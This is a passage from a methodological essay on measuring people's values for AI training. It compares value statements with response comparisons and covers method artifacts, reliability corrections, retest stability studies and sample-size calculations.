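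An artifact in this sense isn't always a distortion. In the example, value statements become two points less accurate when participants no longer get help with writing. The help may have introduced views that participants didn't hold, but it may also have let them say what they meant. A developer choosing a complete procedure would want to keep those two points of accuracy, even though they aren't evidence that stating values is better than comparing responses.

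The researcher could match the two groups either by taking the chatbot away from the people stating values or by giving the people comparing responses a chatbot that asks what matters to them before they choose. The first method might make the statements less accurate, and the second might make the comparisons more accurate. If both methods leave a gap of about 2 points, the result is fairly secure. If one leaves 2 points and the other 6, how much the chatbot helps depends on the approach, so no single figure describes the artifact.

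Matching every feature would be expensive, and some may not matter much. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which half the labelers had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3% of them used it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. The labelers were classifying tweets, so the option might matter more for questions about values.

### The held-out judgments

A model trained on comparisons has an advantage when the held-out judgments are also comparisons, as Bansal and colleagues' comparison-trained model did.

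For example, suppose that in a quarter of the test pairs, the two responses are equally good but one is longer, and judges choose the longer one 60% of the time. A model that learned from comparisons to favor length will predict 60% of these choices correctly, while a model built from statements that never mention length will predict 50%. Over the whole test, the model trained on comparisons scores 2.5 percentage points higher because it shares the judges' bias.

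The judging task therefore needs balanced wording, responses in random order, and responses of similar length within each pair. It also needs more than one kind of question, because "Which response do you prefer?" may favor the model trained on comparisons, while "Which response better reflects how an AI should behave?" may favor the model trained on statements. If the same model wins under both questions, the choice of question is unlikely to explain its lead.

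Changing the outcome measure can matter as much as changing the interface, as it did when Chen and colleagues switched from text measures to measuring other people's perceptions.

### Several values and several methods

When a study measures a single value with two methods and the results disagree, it is hard to tell why. In Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod design, researchers measure several traits, each with several methods, and examine all the correlations. Measures of the same trait should agree across methods, and they should agree more closely than measures of different traits do, even when those share a method. The traits should also relate to one another in much the same way under every method.

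In one study that Campbell and Fiske discuss, researchers measured 57 people's attitudes toward their father, boss and peers with an interview and a checklist of traits. In the interviews, attitudes toward father and boss correlated at 0.64, which looks like evidence of a general attitude toward authority. On the checklist, the correlation was only 0.23. The interview and checklist measures correlated at 0.40 for attitude toward the father, but at −0.10 for attitude toward the boss. Much of the 0.64 therefore seems to have come from the interview method. But the checklist was unreliable, which would weaken any correlation involving it.

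A study of AI values could measure two traits, caution and brevity, by two methods, votes on statements and choices between responses. If support for caution and support for brevity correlated at 0.6 in the votes but at zero in the choices, acquiescence would be a likely reason. If people who voted for caution also tended to choose cautious responses, but not short ones, the two methods would be measuring something in common.

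Saris and colleagues use a statistical version of this idea. In their model, an observed answer *Y* consists of a systematic part *T* and random error *e*, and the systematic part combines the trait *F* with the person's reaction to the method, *M*:

$$Y = hT + e \qquad\qquad T = vF + mM$$

Here *h*² is the reliability and *v*² the validity, and *m*² = 1 − *v*² is the effect of the method. If the true correlation between two traits is ρ, and a single method measures both equally well, the observed correlation is

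$$h^2\,(v^2\rho + m^2)$$

The *m*² term drops out when two values are measured with different methods, provided that people's reactions to the two methods are unrelated. Suppose reliability is 0.8, validity is 0.7 and the method effect is 0.3. Two unrelated values measured with the same method will correlate at 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. Two values with a true correlation of 0.5, measured with different methods, will correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.28. A researcher who ignored the method would think the two pairs were about equally related.

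The full design normally requires at least three traits and three methods, so each person answers nine questions, three versions for each trait. People may remember their first answer and repeat it. Saris and colleagues cite research suggesting that at least 20 minutes should separate two versions of the same question. In their split-ballot design, everyone gets the first method and is randomly assigned one of the other two, so each person answers only six questions. The researchers then combine the groups' data to estimate the whole model.

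Poses, Revilla and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement quality of 67 common social sciences questions across countries and languages*, note that fitting the combined model to one country at a time often produces impossible results, such as negative variances. They first fitted it to all countries together and used the result to stabilize the estimates for each country. Across 28 experiments in the European Social Survey, the average reliability was 0.74, the average validity 0.88 and the average quality 0.65. About a third of the variation in answers was therefore measurement error, even though the survey is known for its high standards. The average quality of individual questions ranged from 0.25 to 0.88.

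*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (2026) adds that researchers still disagree about how to specify these models and that the line between trait and method is often unclear. It proposes measuring each trait with several questions under each method, and checking that those questions measure the same thing before interpreting the correlations. AI studies would need several questions anyway, because one choice between two responses reveals little about how much a person values caution. Each person would have to judge a series of pairs that differ mainly in caution.

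A variance-components analysis splits the variation in answers by source instead of measuring correlations. Some variation arises because people value different things, and some because certain people agree with everything. Variation also arises if a format raises support for some values more than for others, which changes which values reach a constitution. Researchers can separate these sources if each person judges several values in several formats, with some exact repeats. Without the repeats, they can't distinguish a person's particular reaction to one question from a slip. Chen and colleagues used this kind of analysis to separate lasting differences in how people weigh length from differences between conversations.

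### Correcting for unreliable answers

The standard correction for random error starts from how much it weakens a correlation:

$$\text{observed correlation} = \text{true correlation} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

Suppose people's statements and choices have a true correlation of 0.70, and the reliabilities are 0.8 for the statements and 0.6 for the choices. The observed correlation would be 0.70 × √(0.8 × 0.6) = 0.485. Even if the true correlation were perfect, the observed one would be only 0.69.

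Dividing 0.485 by √0.48 recovers the 0.70, but only if the reliabilities are right. If the researcher estimated the reliability of the choices as 0.4 when it was really 0.6, the corrected correlation would be 0.86. The correction also accounts only for random error, and a bias that affects both measures can make the observed correlation too high.

### Asking the same moral question again

Reliability estimates usually come from retests, which studies of AI training rarely include. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants completed up to ten sessions over two weeks, answering 60 questions in each. Every session included the same six questions, with the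 patients and features in a new order.

Boerstler and colleagues measured stability as the share of occasions on which a person made their more frequent choice. In the larger of two studies, stability averaged above 99% for three questions designed to be easy, but 86% to 88% for three controversial ones. Only five of 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six questions.

These percentages look better than ordinary retest figures because of how the researchers defined stability. Someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average, since one side usually comes up more often. For a typical controversial question, 86% stability means two answers from the same person would match about 80% of the time, allowing for differences between people.

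People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one controversial question, these answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the others. Careless clicking therefore doesn't seem to explain the changes. Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature. People changed their answers more often when these weights made the two patients nearly equal, so the changes could reflect indifference as much as error.

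The samples were small, and the participants were probably more diligent than average. Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for the other, but analyzed only the 19 and 52 who answered at least 300 questions. They also dropped any session in which a participant failed an attention check.

They then trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of possible patient pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73% to 75%. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person used one session each and so had much less data. Even simulated participants who followed a fixed rule produced models that agreed only 88% of the time. Part of the apparent change from session to session therefore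 came from fitting models to so few answers.

Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) provide larger samples in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*. In a conjoint survey, people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, whose features the researcher varies at random. The task is much like comparing two AI responses. Clayton and colleagues repeated eight published studies and asked each person's first question again at the end, with the two profiles swapped. On average, people made the same choice 77% of the time, although only moments had passed.

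When a separate survey repeated its questions after a week, people made the same choice between candidates 79.5% of the time, compared with 86.7% to 97.4% for ordinary questions about party and policy. Consistency was similar after moments and after a week, which suggests that most of the inconsistency comes from answering the question rather than from changes of mind, but the two results come from different surveys, so this isn't conclusive. Higher consistency doesn't make the ordinary questions more valid, because people can repeat a familiar party label without considering any trade-off.

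### Estimating the error rate from repeats

The earlier formula for randomly reversed labels required an error rate *e*, and Clayton and colleagues show how to get it from repeated questions. If each answer has an independent chance *e* of being the reverse of what the person prefers, two answers will agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - 2e(1-e) \qquad\qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2 \times \text{agreement} - 1}}{2}$$

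Agreement of 75% implies an error rate of about 15%. Inverting the earlier formula then turns an observed 60% into 64%.

Two ways of asking about the same values can give different results if their error rates differ. Suppose 80% of people favor honest answers over flattering ones. With an error rate of 5% for statements and 15% for comparisons, 77% would favor honesty in the statements and 71% in the comparisons. These error rates are in line with Clayton and colleagues' figures for ordinary questions and paired choices. Researchers should therefore estimate the error rate separately for each approach. Clayton and colleagues also found that reliability differed between groups, and correcting for this reversed about 5% of the group differences they examined.

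They found little sign that reliability depended on which profiles people saw, so they use one error rate for a whole survey. In the kidney experiment, by contrast, answers to easy questions were far more stable than answers to controversial ones, probably because Boerstler and colleagues designed some pairs to have an obvious answer, which random combinations of features rarely produce. One AI response can also be obviously better than another. If 99% of people choose the better of two responses, correcting for a 15% error rate gives an impossible 120%. Researchers studying AI responses should estimate error rates separately for clear and close pairs.

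The correction also assumes that everyone has one true preference, so it would treat someone who likes two responses equally as preferring one of them and making many mistakes.

### How many people an experiment needs

Suppose two groups give one yes/no answer each, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about

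$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

people, where *p* is the average share answering yes. For a 5-point difference near 50%, *n* is about 1,570 per group, or 3,140 in total.

Measuring the artifact takes more people because the researcher has to compare two gaps. The random errors of all four groups enter the calculation, which doubles the number needed in each group. Detecting a 5-point difference between the gaps takes about 3,140 people per group, or 12,560 in total. The 6-point difference in the invented example would take about 2,180 per group.

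Even then, the estimated artifact share of 75% would be uncertain. With 2,180 independent judgments in each group, the gaps of 8 and 2 points would each have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the share could be anywhere from just under 40% to more than 100%. The experiment would probably show that the interfaces mattered, but not whether they caused half of the gap or all of it.

Existing comparisons are far smaller. Bell and colleagues had about 50 people in each test, Chung and colleagues 60, Kirk and colleagues 530, and Hitzig and colleagues 982. With groups of 500 and 300, Klingefjord and colleagues would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 10 percentage points on a yes/no question that divided respondents evenly. Clayton and colleagues had 9,472 respondents, but spread them over thirteen surveys.

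### Cheaper designs

Researchers can recruit fewer people if each one answers more questions. Suppose everyone answers ten yes/no questions under each of the four conditions, and a tenth of the variation comes from lasting differences between people, which cancel out. About 280 people would be enough to detect the 5-point difference between gaps, provided the conditions affect everyone alike. They would still give about 11,300 answers, so the saving is mostly in recruitment. The questions would also have to cover many topics, because researchers can learn little about people's views on medical advice from 40 answers about abortion.

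The main risk is an order effect between the tasks. The researcher could separate the tasks by a week or two and randomize which comes first, or have each person use one approach under both interfaces.

Testing also requires fewer judgments if all the trained models predict the same held-out set. Only the judgments on which two models disagree help distinguish them. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, detecting a 5-point difference in accuracy takes about 620 independent judgments instead of 3,140. But this calculation accounts only for random variation in the test judgments. Another random group of participants might have written different statements and produced a better or worse model. Researchers should therefore train several models for each condition, each on answers from different participants.

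Some checks need no new participants. Chen and colleagues randomly reassigned people's stated priorities to other people 1,000 times. If a person's own priorities predict their choices no better than a stranger's do, the stated priorities contain no information specific to that person, at least by that measure. With the text measures, the correct matches did not predict choices reliably better than the random ones (p = 0.17).

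A developer who is already collecting comparisons could most simply add one repeated question at the end. None of Clayton and colleagues' respondents reported noticing the repeat. With 1,000 labelers, the developer could estimate how often people give the same answer twice to within about 3 percentage points. To also measure the effect of wording, the developer could repeat the question exactly for a random half of labelers and reword it for the rest. If 77% gave the same answer to the exact repeat and 70% to the reworded one, the change in wording would account for the 7-point difference. Detecting a difference of that size would take about 1,240 labelers, each answering one extra question.
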